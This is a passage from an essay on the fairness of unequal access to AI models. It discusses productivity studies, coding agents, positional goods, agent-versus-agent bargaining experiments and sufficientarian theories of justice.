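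A better model would change these odds. If every suggestion were good, poor judgement would do little harm, and the weaker owners might gain most, as the weaker workers did in customer support. The Kenyan result is therefore better evidence about GPT-4 in 2023 than about the advice a shopkeeper could get today. It probably still applies to tasks just beyond the ability of today's models. Cui and colleagues report that GPT-4 raised productivity by 12 to 25 percent on 18 tasks designed to resemble a consultant's daily work. But *When the Scaffold Stays On* notes that on a task outside GPT-4's capabilities, consultants who used it were 19 percent less likely to reach a correct solution.

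Skill at using AI also matters, and people who are good at their jobs may lack it. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) calls this skill AI interaction competence, the ability to state a goal, interpret an uncertain answer and refine it. In its experiment, light training and guidance reduced the differences between users without lowering their average performance. If this holds outside education, where the experiment took place, training may be a much cheaper way to reduce inequality than wider access to the strongest models.

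People also differ in what they retain when the AI is gone, so two people who do equally good work with it can perform very differently later. During outages of the customer support assistant, workers who had followed its suggestions closely still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived, but those who had mostly ignored it did not. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which participants who relied heavily on AI did well on the task even when they paid little attention to the task itself. However, they did substantially better in a follow-up only if they had also engaged closely with the task.

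### Agents that do whole tasks

All these tools helped a person do the work. An agent does much more of it alone, and Sharp and colleagues think it is far from clear that agents would have the same levelling effect.

Some evidence from software development supports their doubt. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied a coding agent in Cursor, a program for writing code, and RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises the results. After the agent became the default, organisations with access to it merged 39 percent more code changes per week, relative to organisations without it. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code about 6 percent more often, whereas less experienced developers had accepted more code from autocomplete. The trade publication LeadDev adds that experienced developers were more likely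 to ask the agent to plan or explain. But developers who accept more code do not necessarily gain more from it, so this is only indirect evidence that agents help experienced developers more.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found a different pattern at Microsoft in the first four months of 2026, when engineers could use Anthropic's Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who adopted either agent merged about 24 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to code) than the researchers estimate they would have without it. Mid-level engineers merged about 21 percent more in a week with three days of agent use than in a week with none, and the increases were larger for both junior engineers and senior managers.

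This study is large but has several weaknesses. Engineers decided for themselves when to use the agents, and may have used them most in weeks with easier work. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. A count of merged changes measures volume better than value, which matters especially for juniors. One engineer in the company's survey doubted that juniors would use agents as effectively, because they "don't know what they don't know".

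Experienced developers seem to agree that agents need supervision. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and a survey of 99 developers, found that the developers planned the work, watched the agent closely and kept it away from complex tasks. A novice who can't tell whether the agent's work is good is in much the same position as the weaker Kenyan owners.

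Agents may also fail to help skilled people at first. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes an industry test in which engineers with a coding agent did not finish more tasks, work faster or produce better-functioning results than engineers without one. The agent users' inexperience with agents was a major factor. The gap in code quality between the two groups shrank from the first test day to the second, but the gap in how well the code worked mostly remained.

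### Who has no access and who chooses not to use it

About 30 to 40 percent of the developers Cui and colleagues studied never tried Copilot, although their employers offered it and it ran inside software they already used. Differences in use therefore don't always come from differences in access. Sharp and colleagues distinguish between people who have no agent available, people who could get one but are held back by its price, its language or their own digital skills, and people who decline for ethical or practical reasons.

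Choices like these were easy to change. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks after an email announced it. Months later the company sent two reminders, and within two weeks the figure was 42.5 percent. Accenture gave one group access in July 2023, along with training and encouragement from managers. By the following April, 69 percent of that group had tried Copilot, compared with 24 percent of colleagues who got access in December. The July group's extra months of access explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

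At Microsoft in 2026, an engineer's odds of trying the coding agent Copilot CLI were more than three times as high if over a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it. Murphy-Hill et al. caution that similar people tend to work together, so coworkers' use may not be the cause. Junior engineers had 13 to 14 percent lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level engineers, even though juniors who used agents seem to have gained more.

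Someone who ignores an email about a free tool has a much weaker complaint than a hospital engineer whom Anthropic refused access. But a person may also go without AI because nobody nearby uses it and they never see its value. That seems closer to bad luck than to a considered choice, and an employer or a school can help without changing who may use which model.

### Use and affordability across incomes and countries

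Researchers know much less about how AI use varies by income and country than about what AI does for people who have it. Sharp and colleagues cite rapid growth in ChatGPT use in low- and middle-income countries, which they attribute partly to people being able to use it in ordinary language. But in August 2026 they wrote that researchers still need to measure how the use of AI agents varies by income and region.

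Counts of users can also hide large differences in what people do with AI. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), only 16 percent of the AI users surveyed were advanced users, who run agents on work with many steps. Microsoft sells such agents. The figure also leaves out people who don't use AI, so the proportion among all workers must be lower.

The Kenyan study gives a rough idea of whether people can afford AI. When it began, about half a year after ChatGPT's launch, 36 percent of the owners already used ChatGPT at least weekly. The owners were not typical Kenyans, since the researchers recruited them through online adverts and just over half had finished college. Even so, a ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month would have taken a seventh of their average profit, which was 19,550 shillings a month, or about $140 at the time.

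Paying by the amount used is far cheaper for someone who needs only occasional advice. During the whole study, the adviser wrote the average owner about 2,300 words. At December 2026 prices for Claude Fable 5.2, that would cost about 12 cents, plus a little for reading the questions. At the other extreme, Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a report about a Meta employee who used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens.

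A Kenyan shopkeeper could afford occasional advice from one of the best public models, if someone offers it for small payments. Hardly anyone could afford to run agents on the Meta employee's scale. For ordinary users, price now seems to limit how much AI they can use more than the quality of the AI.

### Will the benefits spread?

Philosophers who favour enhancement have long argued that early inequality in access is temporary. Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu, Walter Veit, and Allen Buchanan defend versions of this argument. On this view, rich people buy a new technology while it is expensive and works badly. Their money pays for improvements, competition lowers the price, and everyone else gets a better version later. People who never use it also benefit, because users make more discoveries and produce more. If they are right, banning an enhancement for the sake of equality would mostly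 delay its benefits to the poor.

Buchanan's *Enhancement and the Ethics of Development* (2008) compares enhancement with literacy, which also began as the advantage of a few. States spread literacy through schools, partly because people who can read produce more, and Buchanan thinks governments would have the same reason to spread other enhancements that raise productivity. This argument does not rely on markets alone to spread enhancements, and it fits well with proposals to guarantee everyone a minimum of AI access.

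The early steps of the argument apply well to AI, since ChatGPT reached poorer countries quickly and a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. But if the most capable models stay expensive, as Leicht expects, users who wait a year for prices to fall will get what the rich had a year earlier, while the rich will be using something better.

Suppose the best model's ability at some useful task doubles every year, and most people get each model a year late. Their models improve at the same rate as the newest ones but always have half the ability. Everyone gains, as the diffusion argument predicts, but the latecomers never catch up, as Leicht argues. Literacy was different because there is a limit to how well anyone needs to read, so people who learned late could catch up. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar limit.

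How much the delay matters depends on the use. A model that explains a tax form well will still explain it well after a stronger one appears. But a year's delay could do harm when a person's agent has to bargain with a better one, or when people attacking a hospital already have the newer model.

Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses, which is close to Leicht's view. They also acknowledge that where the gains from a stronger model diminish, a cheaper tier may be good enough for most purposes.

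A more serious problem is that the diffusion argument depends on the seller wanting more customers. Anthropic was not offering Mythos Preview to the small hospital in April, and its November pause keeps its next frontier models from the public for now. Competition can't lower the price of a model that isn't for sale, although it may lead another developer to release a similar one.

### Comparing a strong model with a weaker one

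Nearly all these studies compare people who have AI with people who have none. The disputes over access in 2026 are mostly about the strongest models, and almost anyone who is refused one can still use a fairly strong model. Hardly any research measures how much more the strongest model would help the user.

A few results come close. Customer support workers who joined late got a newer version of the assistant, and they gained about as much in their first month as earlier users had. But these were updates to one product, probably much smaller than the step between two generations of frontier models. In Kenya, 38 percent of the owners without the adviser already used ChatGPT at least weekly, so for them the experiment compared a tailored GPT-4 adviser with the help they could get from ChatGPT on their own. The adviser's effect did not differ clearly between frequent ChatGPT users and other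 owners.

At Microsoft, engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged about 25 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used it, compared with 11 percent for those who used only Claude Code. But the two groups got their tools in different ways, and the tools may differ in much more than model strength. Sharp and colleagues propose measuring the gap between free and premium agents on standard tasks, which would be a useful start but would not account for differences between users.

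To learn who gains from a stronger model, researchers would have to randomly assign models of different strength to similar people and compare the results by prior skill. I could not predict the outcome with much confidence.

A stronger model makes fewer bad suggestions, which should help people with poor judgement most. But people also use it for harder tasks, where only an expert may notice a mistake. For the hospital, the relevant comparison in April was between what its own engineers would have found and repaired with Mythos Preview and with the best model then on public sale. Benchmarks compare only the models.

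## When does one person's AI advantage make others worse off?

If a customer support worker solves more problems with an AI assistant, colleagues without an assistant can still solve as many as before. But if the company has only one promotion, one of those colleagues may lose it to the worker who has one. Whether unequal access to AI harms people without it depends largely on whether they compete with those who have it, and on how much of the AI's benefit comes from beating someone else.

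### Goods whose value depends on what others have

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), but never defined it clearly. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs a definition from Hirsch's examples, which include old master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. On this reading, positional goods are scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. A richer economy can make more shoes, but not more houses with the best view of the bay. Those houses go to the people with the most money, and leadership jobs go to the people with the best qualifications. Hirsch worried that this competition was wasteful, because when more people study for the same leadership jobs, everyone needs more years of education to get one.

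Most philosophers now use the term in the sense introduced earlier, in which a good's value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. That sense comes from a 2006 paper by Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, whose main examples are education, legal representation and political influence. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, gives the example of a bachelor's degree, which is more useful for getting a job when the other applicants are less qualified.

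An attractive job is positional in Hirsch's sense, and a strong AI model is positional in Brighouse and Swift's sense when people use it to compete for that job. Developers can change how many people have the model, but that alone does not increase the number of attractive jobs.

Few goods are purely positional. Cass's example of one is a gold medal, which is valuable because its holder beat everyone else and would lose that value if every runner got one. Learning a subject is worth something no matter how much other people know. Brighouse and Swift count even health as partly positional, because healthy people compete better for jobs, though people mainly want health for its own sake. AI is more like education or health than like a medal, because a model that improves someone's job application can also explain their diagnosis.

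### An invented example with ten rivals

Suppose ten people compete. Each person's payoff is their own capability minus p times the average capability of the other nine, where p measures how positional the capability is. All numbers here are invented. Everyone starts with a capability of 100 and p is 0.8, so each person's payoff is 100 − (0.8 × 100) = 20.

One of the ten people gets a strong model and rises from 100 to 150, which raises that person's payoff by 50. The other nine now face an average rival at about 105.6 instead of 100, which lowers each one's payoff by about 4.4, or 40 in total. If all ten rise to 150, each has a payoff of 150 − 120 = 30. Each gains only 10, because their rivals' progress cancels 40 of the 50.

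Now suppose that access costs 12. Whatever the others do, having access raises a person's payoff by 50 before that cost, so everyone buys it. Each person ends up with 18, which is 2 less than when nobody had the model. Refusing to buy would be worse, since a person who refused while the other nine bought would end up with 100 − 120 = −20. This is an arms race, in which each person's best choice leaves all of them worse off.

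The result depends heavily on p:

| | p = 0 | p = 0.8 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to one person who rises alone | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Combined loss of the other nine | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Gain to each if all ten rise | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| The same after each pays 12 | 38 | −2 | −12 |

At p = 0, nobody's AI affects anyone else, so nobody can object to another person's advantage on the grounds that it harms them. At p = 1, AI only moves benefits from one rival to another, and whatever they pay for it is wasted. If access costs 12, the group gains from universal access only when p is below 0.76. If it costs 5, everyone comes out 5 ahead even when p is 0.8.

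In this example, being excluded harms a person far more than the arms race does. The one person without the model loses 40, whereas each person loses only 2 if all ten buy it. So an excluded person can have a strong complaint about a technology even when it doesn't benefit the group as a whole.

In many real contests, the harm is spread less evenly than in the formula. Tyssedal imagines ten candidates for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the fourth-place candidate uses AI to overtake the third, the third-place candidate loses a job, perhaps without ever learning why, and the other eight lose nothing.

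### Medicine, exams, hiring and lawsuits

When a model helps a patient get the right diagnosis, no other patient is worse off, so p is close to zero. But treatment can be scarce. If a clinic has ten free appointments this week, a patient whose agent checks for cancellations every minute will get one sooner, and someone else will wait longer. Sharp and colleagues suggest, as a possibility rather than a finding, that affluent people could use premium agents to get better results from healthcare and legal systems.

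In computer security, p can even be negative, since the small hospital also benefits when the bank's engineer finds a flaw in software they both use and the maker fixes it. But if the bank improves only its own systems and attackers move on to easier targets, the bank's gain is partly the hospital's loss.

Whether an AI tutor gives one student an advantage at others' expense depends largely on how the exam is graded. If only the top tenth of students can get the top grade, a student who gets it with a tutor's help takes that place from someone else. If the exam has a fixed pass mark, as a driving test does, using the tutor harms nobody directly. In both cases, the student has probably learned something. A student who has AI write the answers during the exam may get the same grade without learning anything, so the benefit is almost purely positional, meaning that it comes from looking better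 relative to others.

Job applicants compete for a roughly fixed number of openings at any one time, so p is high. Giving all of them the same AI may not help those who are behind. If every applicant sends an excellent cover letter, employers learn little from the letters. They might set a skills test instead, which could be fairer, or they might rely on recommendations from friends, which would be worse for applicants with few connections. Over several years p may be lower, since AI could help companies grow and hire more people.

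In a lawsuit one side's win is usually the other's loss, so p is close to 1 for the two parties. But the other side's loss isn't always bad. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy. If a tenant with a good case uses AI to beat a landlord whose lawyer used to win such cases, the landlord is worse off but had no right to win. The formula can show who loses from someone's AI advantage, but not whether they were entitled to what they lost.

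### When unequal agents bargain

When two people bargain over a price, every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller doesn't get. Researchers have tested what happens when AI agents of unequal strength do the bargaining.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models negotiate with one another for up to 30 rounds over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, the buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. To measure the disadvantage of having a weaker agent, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak, and compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing.

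When DeepSeek-R1 was both buyer and seller, the buyer got an average discount of about 6 percent. Against a weak seller, it got 11 to 17 percent, and the seller took in 7 to 14 percent less. Weak buyers lost less, paying only 1 to 2 percent more than a strong buyer would have. The seller's model also mattered more in the wider set of negotiations. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If this holds in real markets, a small shop using a cheap agent could lose more than a shopper using one.

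Some agents would have cost their users money against almost any opponent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, exceeded its user's budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with less than 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Some weaker buyer agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. A buyer needs a competent agent to avoid these mistakes, but not necessarily one as strong as the seller's.

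The models in this study are old, but *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), which covers newer models and simpler bargaining games, links similar exploitation to biases that have persisted as models improved. Zhu and colleagues used no human customers, so their results can't show whether the losing side would notice.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a relevant experiment. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The deals in one of the all-Opus runs were real, and people met afterwards to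 exchange the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given that the median price was $12. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 in one run, and an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The price differences only move money between buyer and seller, but some of the extra deals may be trades that benefited both sides and would not otherwise have happened.

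The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the deals Opus made at 4.05 and those Haiku made at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. Participants could see their results from all four runs side by side, which ordinary customers couldn't, but each run gave them different purchases and sales, so the results weren't easy to compare. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and people might watch prices more closely when buying a car.

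If this result holds more widely, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nobody is losing. Customers who don't know they overpaid have no reason to get a better agent.

In a third experiment, people differed in how they instructed their agents. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for agents that would bargain over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a car from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that grew with their share. Since they all had the same goal, differences in taste should not have affected the results.

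According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions*, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), outcomes varied at least as much when AI agents bargained for people as when people bargained for themselves. The text of the instructions people gave their agents explained about 63 percent of the variation, and their personal characteristics about 17 percent. The paper calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", and the abstract suggests that it may become a new source of inequality. The study focused on what people earned, not on whether those who did worse noticed.

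Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference. In Anthropic's experiment the model mattered, but telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect. I suspect the results differ mostly because the car sellers and buyers wrote and tested whole strategies, whereas Anthropic's employees gave a few preferences in under ten minutes. A better model may also help mainly against a worse one. If the models on both sides of the car sale improved together, their gains would cancel out, as they do in the invented example when p is 1.

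### When a better model comes out

The ten rivals bought their model only once, whereas real users have to decide again within months, when a stronger one comes out. Sparrow (2015) argues in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* that this kind of progress could make enhancement not worthwhile even for people who get the best version available.

Sparrow is thinking mainly of enhancements such as altered genes and brain implants. Suppose these improve as fast as consumer electronics, so that the best one seems clumsy within five years. People would then be at their peak relative to others for two or three years in their early twenties, instead of 20 or 30 years as now. After that they would spend decades competing with younger people who had better versions, and living with envy and regret at not having waited. Each person would still have a reason to accept the enhancement, because refusing would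 leave them further behind, but all of them might prefer a world in which nobody could have it. Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race" and concludes that a society could reasonably ban enhancements that lead to one.

The argument depends on several premises:

- progress is fast and continues;
- people can't replace an old enhancement with a new one;
- they go on competing for jobs and status;
- the other benefits of enhancement, including what people gain from the abilities of others, don't make up for their lost rank.

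The first premise fits AI even better than it fits Sparrow's own examples. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and November 2026, and people still compete for jobs and status. But the second premise fails for most software. Switching to a new model takes no surgery, and a 50-year-old can do it on the same day as a 20-year-old. Sparrow accepts that people who can update need not fear obsolescence.

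Cost can still prevent people from updating. Like Leicht, Sparrow expects the newest technology to stay expensive, so some people may be able to afford the best version only once. Sparrow also doubts the state could solve this, because it would have to enhance the whole population again every few years. Repeated updates are a much smaller obstacle with AI, since the state would only have to keep paying for subscriptions.

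The invented example can show how upgrading affects the fourth premise. Suppose a new model each year adds another 50 points of capability, and the newest one always costs 12 a year. With p at 0.8, each rival has 18 in the first year but 28 in the second, which is more than the 20 they had without AI, because the part of the benefit that doesn't depend on rank grows while the fee stays the same. With p at 1, the whole benefit depends on rank, so each rival loses 12 every year. With p at 0.8, someone who keeps the first year's model in the second year has 150 − 160 = −10, even if that model is now free. So an AI rat race may benefit people who can keep paying for the newest model and mainly harm those who can't.

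Sparrow also describes a person who never learns to read because an implant gives them direct access to the internet. If the maker goes out of business and the implant stops working, that person is worse off than someone who never had one. Software users run a similar risk if they never learn to do the work themselves. Anthropic's customers faced this risk in June, when both its newest models went offline. A person's training is also much harder to update than their software. Someone who spent years learning to find flaws by hand may lose most of that advantage when a new model comes out, whether or not they use AI.

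### A conference that limits its contestants

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to limit a race of this kind without banning AI. Its two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each, according to the program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). In November 2026 the conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665. The committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and this probably explains much of the increase.

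If submissions to a conference double and it accepts about as many papers as before, the average submission is half as likely to be accepted, and reviewers have about twice as much to read. An author who submits ten papers instead of two improves their own chances at the expense of other authors, who then have a reason to do the same.

The committee's experimental rules allow authors and reviewers to use AI, but limit each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work.

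The cap removes one advantage of running many agents, since a researcher with a large computing budget gains nothing from a sixth paper. That researcher can still spend more on each of the five. The total still doubled under the cap, perhaps because few authors wanted to submit more than five papers. The names and videos may do more, because they make it embarrassing to submit work that no author understands.

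Some of the increase is also good for the field. A correct proof is useful to other researchers whether or not its author gets to present it. So p is well below 1 for the research itself, even if it is close to 1 for places at the conference. If STOC had rejected all work done with AI, it would have reduced the competition but also lost those results.

### Changing the contest, widening access or levelling down

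Where p is high, it often makes sense to change the contest. Cass discusses "depositionalization", which means weakening the link between a person's rank and what they get. For example, employers could consider only the qualifications a job requires, and an exam board could set a fixed pass mark. An online marketplace could give buyers and sellers the same model, as Anthropic did in two of its runs. This would be especially useful if people can't tell when their agent is getting them a bad deal.

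Wider access helps the people who would otherwise be left out, but it does not create more of what people compete for. In the invented example with p at 0.8, if nine people buy the model and the tenth has no access, the nine have about 22 each and the tenth has −20. If the tenth person buys it too, all ten have 18. The worst-off person gains 38 and the others lose about 4 each, so a prioritarian would probably support the change, but the nine have a reason to prefer that the tenth stays out.

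The third option is levelling down, which means making a distribution more equal by taking from some without giving to anyone. The usual objection is that this harms some people and helps nobody. Brighouse and Swift reply that if the people at the top have less of a positional good, what everyone below them has becomes worth more, so even people who don't value equality for its own sake have a reason to want such goods shared equally.

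Tyssedal argues that this reply fails, with an example of ten candidates and three jobs. If the best-educated candidates have less education but keep their rank, the same three people get the jobs. If all ten have the same education, there are still only three jobs, and employers must choose in some other way, which may be no better for those who lost before. Christopher Freiman's *Priority and Position* (2014) is an earlier criticism of the same view. According to Cass, Freiman argues that unequal education may help the economy grow and so create better jobs for people at the bottom.

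I think Tyssedal is right about jobs but not about bargaining. When people compete for a fixed number of jobs, only their rank matters, so narrowing the gap between them without changing their order helps nobody. In a negotiation, the size of the gap matters too. If a seller has to use Haiku instead of Opus, the buyer pays less, even if the buyer's own agent is no better than before. Taking a strong model away from one side can therefore benefit the other, so the levelling-down objection does not apply.

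Withholding AI from everyone is harder to defend. In the invented example, with p at 0.8 and a price of 12, it would leave each of the ten people 2 better off by preventing a wasteful race. But it would leave each of them 13 worse off with p at 0.5, and 38 worse off with p at 0. A general-purpose model has uses at every level of p. The tenant who needs it to answer the landlord's lawyer may also need it to understand a diagnosis. An exam board can keep AI out of the exam hall for three hours without taking it away from patients, but a government that withheld it from everyone would stop people from using it to understand a diagnosis as well as to compete for grades.

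## Is it fair if everyone has good-enough AI while a few have the best?

A society can make sure everyone has enough access to AI without taking strong models away from anyone. In December 2026, many people in rich countries are close to having enough. They can use a fairly strong model cheaply, while vetted organisations and big spenders have something better. Whether this is unfair to them depends on whether justice requires equal access or only enough access.

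### The doctrine of sufficiency

In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that justice requires only enough. Paula Casal later divided this view, sufficientarianism, into two claims:

- the positive thesis, that it is important for everyone to have enough;
- the negative thesis, that once everyone has enough, it does not matter how unequally people share the rest.

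Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only 40 units exist. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people can save those eight. Something similar can happen with AI. Suppose a charity has $400 to spend on AI help for ten tenants, and a usable answer to an eviction claim costs $50. If it spends $40 on each tenant, all ten get unfinished answers, though the same money could buy usable answers for eight.

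According to Frankfurt, a person has enough money when it is reasonable for them to be content with having no more. The same standard seems right for many uses of AI. Someone who plans a garden with a free chatbot has no obvious complaint against an investment fund that runs a thousand agents.

Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) accepts the positive thesis but objects to the negative one. Even if it matters a great deal that people have enough, it does not follow that the distribution above that level doesn't matter. Suppose everyone has good-enough AI and a provider finds spare computing power, which it could use to give every user a little more or give entirely to the richest tenth. The negative thesis implies that justice gives no reason to prefer the first option, which is hard to believe. Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007) summarises Casal's conclusion as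 the view that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but not replace them.

The negative thesis also makes it hard to choose a threshold. If the threshold is low, very large inequalities above it don't count under this view. If it is high, almost nobody has enough, so the thesis rarely applies.

Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, replaces the negative thesis with the weaker claim that once people have enough, the reasons for benefiting them further change but do not disappear.

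Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose 4 units of useful AI are enough, and the reason to give one more unit to someone who has none has a weight of 10. A prioritarian might lower the weight by 1 for each unit a person already has, so it would be 5 for someone with 5 units and 1 for someone with 9. On the negative thesis, neither of these two people has priority, because both have enough. On Shields's view, the weight could fall at the prioritarian's rate to 7 at 3 units, then drop to 2 at the threshold of 4 and decline slowly after that. The person with 5 units might still have a slightly stronger claim than the person with 9, but anyone below the threshold would have a much stronger claim than either.

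A change of this kind makes sense if some reasons can be fully satisfied. For example, the reason to help a tenant understand a court letter ends once she understands it, but there could always be a reason to make her richer. Shields thinks many of our strongest reasons for benefiting people support such a change. Timmer (2021) counts both versions as sufficientarian. *Why not More Equality?* describes Shields as agnostic about inequality above the threshold, whereas Frankfurt was indifferent to it. Shields's version therefore avoids Casal's objection, but it needs another principle to determine how much the gap between good-enough AI and the best AI matters.

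### What "enough AI" could mean

*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) points out that anyone who wants people to have enough has to say what they should have enough of and how much is enough. For AI there are at least three possible standards.

A government could define "good enough" as a fixed level of capability, such as a model at least as good as GPT‑5.5. Officials could easily check whether this standard was met, and meeting it would get cheaper every year. But a fixed level can be too low from the start. GPT-4 was one of the best models in 2023, and its advice still seems to have harmed the weaker Kenyan business owners. A fixed level can also become too low as the world changes.

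If good enough were defined relative to the frontier, for example as no more than a year behind the best model, the standard would rise automatically. But "the best model" could mean the strongest on general sale, the strongest available to vetted users, or the strongest that a developer uses internally, which outsiders can rarely measure. The gap can also shrink without helping anybody. If every developer stopped releasing new models for a year, people with old ones would catch up by this measure, although they could do no more than before.

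The third possible standard is what people are able to do. Under it, everyone should be able to understand a lease, answer a court claim, apply for a benefit and follow a diagnosis, with whatever mix of AI, skill and human help this takes. This standard is the most attractive of the three because most people care about AI for what it lets them do, but it is also the hardest to check.

Basili and colleagues propose a precise rule for mixtures. It lists several combinations that each count as enough, and a person passes by matching or exceeding at least one of them in every respect. Suppose a legal aid office grades a tenant's AI from 0 to 3 and her access to human advice from 0 to 2. It might accept either the best AI with no adviser, (3, 0), or basic AI with a good adviser, (1, 2). A tenant at (2, 1) fails because her AI is too weak for her to manage alone and she gets too little advice to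 make up for it.

Under one of Basili and colleagues' conditions for such rules, whether a person has enough cannot depend on what anyone else has. A threshold set relative to frontier AI breaks this condition. A standard based on what people can do satisfies it, but the amount of AI a person needs to meet that standard may still depend on others. Cass quotes Adam Smith's version of this point. A European labourer in Smith's day would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Amartya Sen generalised the point in 1983, arguing that poverty is absolute in terms of what people can do but relative in terms of the goods they need to do it.

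Somebody still has to choose the threshold. Basili and colleagues prove that a group with an odd number of members can do this by simple majority without giving anyone a reason to vote dishonestly. They assume that each member has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it. Sharp and colleagues suggest using citizens' assemblies and polls taken after deliberation to find out which gaps in AI capability the public would accept.

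### When the landlord gets a better model

A tenant receives an eviction notice that claims she owes three months' rent. Her AI model explains the notice, finds the deadline for a reply, checks her bank records against the lease and drafts an answer. Her model is good enough for this purpose, and the landlord's is about equally good.

Then the landlord switches to a much stronger model. It searches years of messages for anything that hurts the tenant's case and answers each of her arguments within an hour. Her model is as good as it was the week before, but she is now more likely to lose.

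For example, suppose the law is unclear, and each side's chance of winning equals its AI capability divided by the total for both sides. At first each has a capability of 50, so the tenant's chance is 50 percent. If the landlord's capability rises to 150, her chance falls to 50 / 200 = 25 percent. Suppose a tenant has enough AI capability if her chance in such a case is at least 40 percent. She would now need 100, twice the 50 that was more than enough before. The court could instead limit the landlord to 75, which would give her a 50 / 125 = 40 percent chance with her original capability.

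So even a sufficientarian who doesn't value equality in itself has to support limiting the gap between the two models. The same is true of a prioritarian if the tenant is badly off. Cass's convergence thesis is that egalitarians, prioritarians and sufficientarians may all favour an equal or not too unequal distribution of positional goods. They may even favour levelling down. T. M. Scanlon gives a reason for this in the case of wealth, which is that great wealth at the top can stigmatise everyone else.

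In the example, convergence requires only that the tenant have two-thirds of the landlord's capability, whatever level he has. She also has no claim to protection from every improvement in his model. If he learns from it that his notice is defective and sends a proper one, she loses a defence, but only because he now obeys the law. Some of her own model's help, such as explaining the deadline, remains as useful to her as it was before his model improved.

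Cass objects that equality may not be the best way to help the worse-off, even when a good is positional. One alternative is growth, because losing this flat does the tenant less harm if the city has many similar flats at similar rents. The other is to weaken the link between having the better model and winning. A housing court could limit each side to ten pages, have the judge question both parties, or use its own AI to check the rent records. The tenant's chance of winning might then return to 40 percent while the landlord keeps his model.

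Which of these works best is an empirical matter, as Cass accepts. New flats take years to build, and the tenant's hearing may be next month. A page limit is much quicker to introduce, and it would also help tenants who have no AI. But it wouldn't help a tenant who can't find the relevant facts in her own records. Courts would probably need both a guaranteed minimum level of AI for tenants and rules that make a large advantage less useful.

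### Equality among citizens

Cass argues that the convergence thesis does hold for one good, people's status as citizens. Employers could stop rewarding extra qualifications, but equal citizenship, like a gold medal, is by nature a matter of rank. It means ranking neither above nor below other people. If some citizens have higher status, others by definition have lower status, and growth can't change this. Having enough civic status therefore means having equal status.

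Civic status in this sense has three elements. First, people have the goods that make them equal citizens, such as basic liberties and an adequate education. Second, the state gives them these goods because they are equals, not out of pity. Third, everyone knows both of these things.

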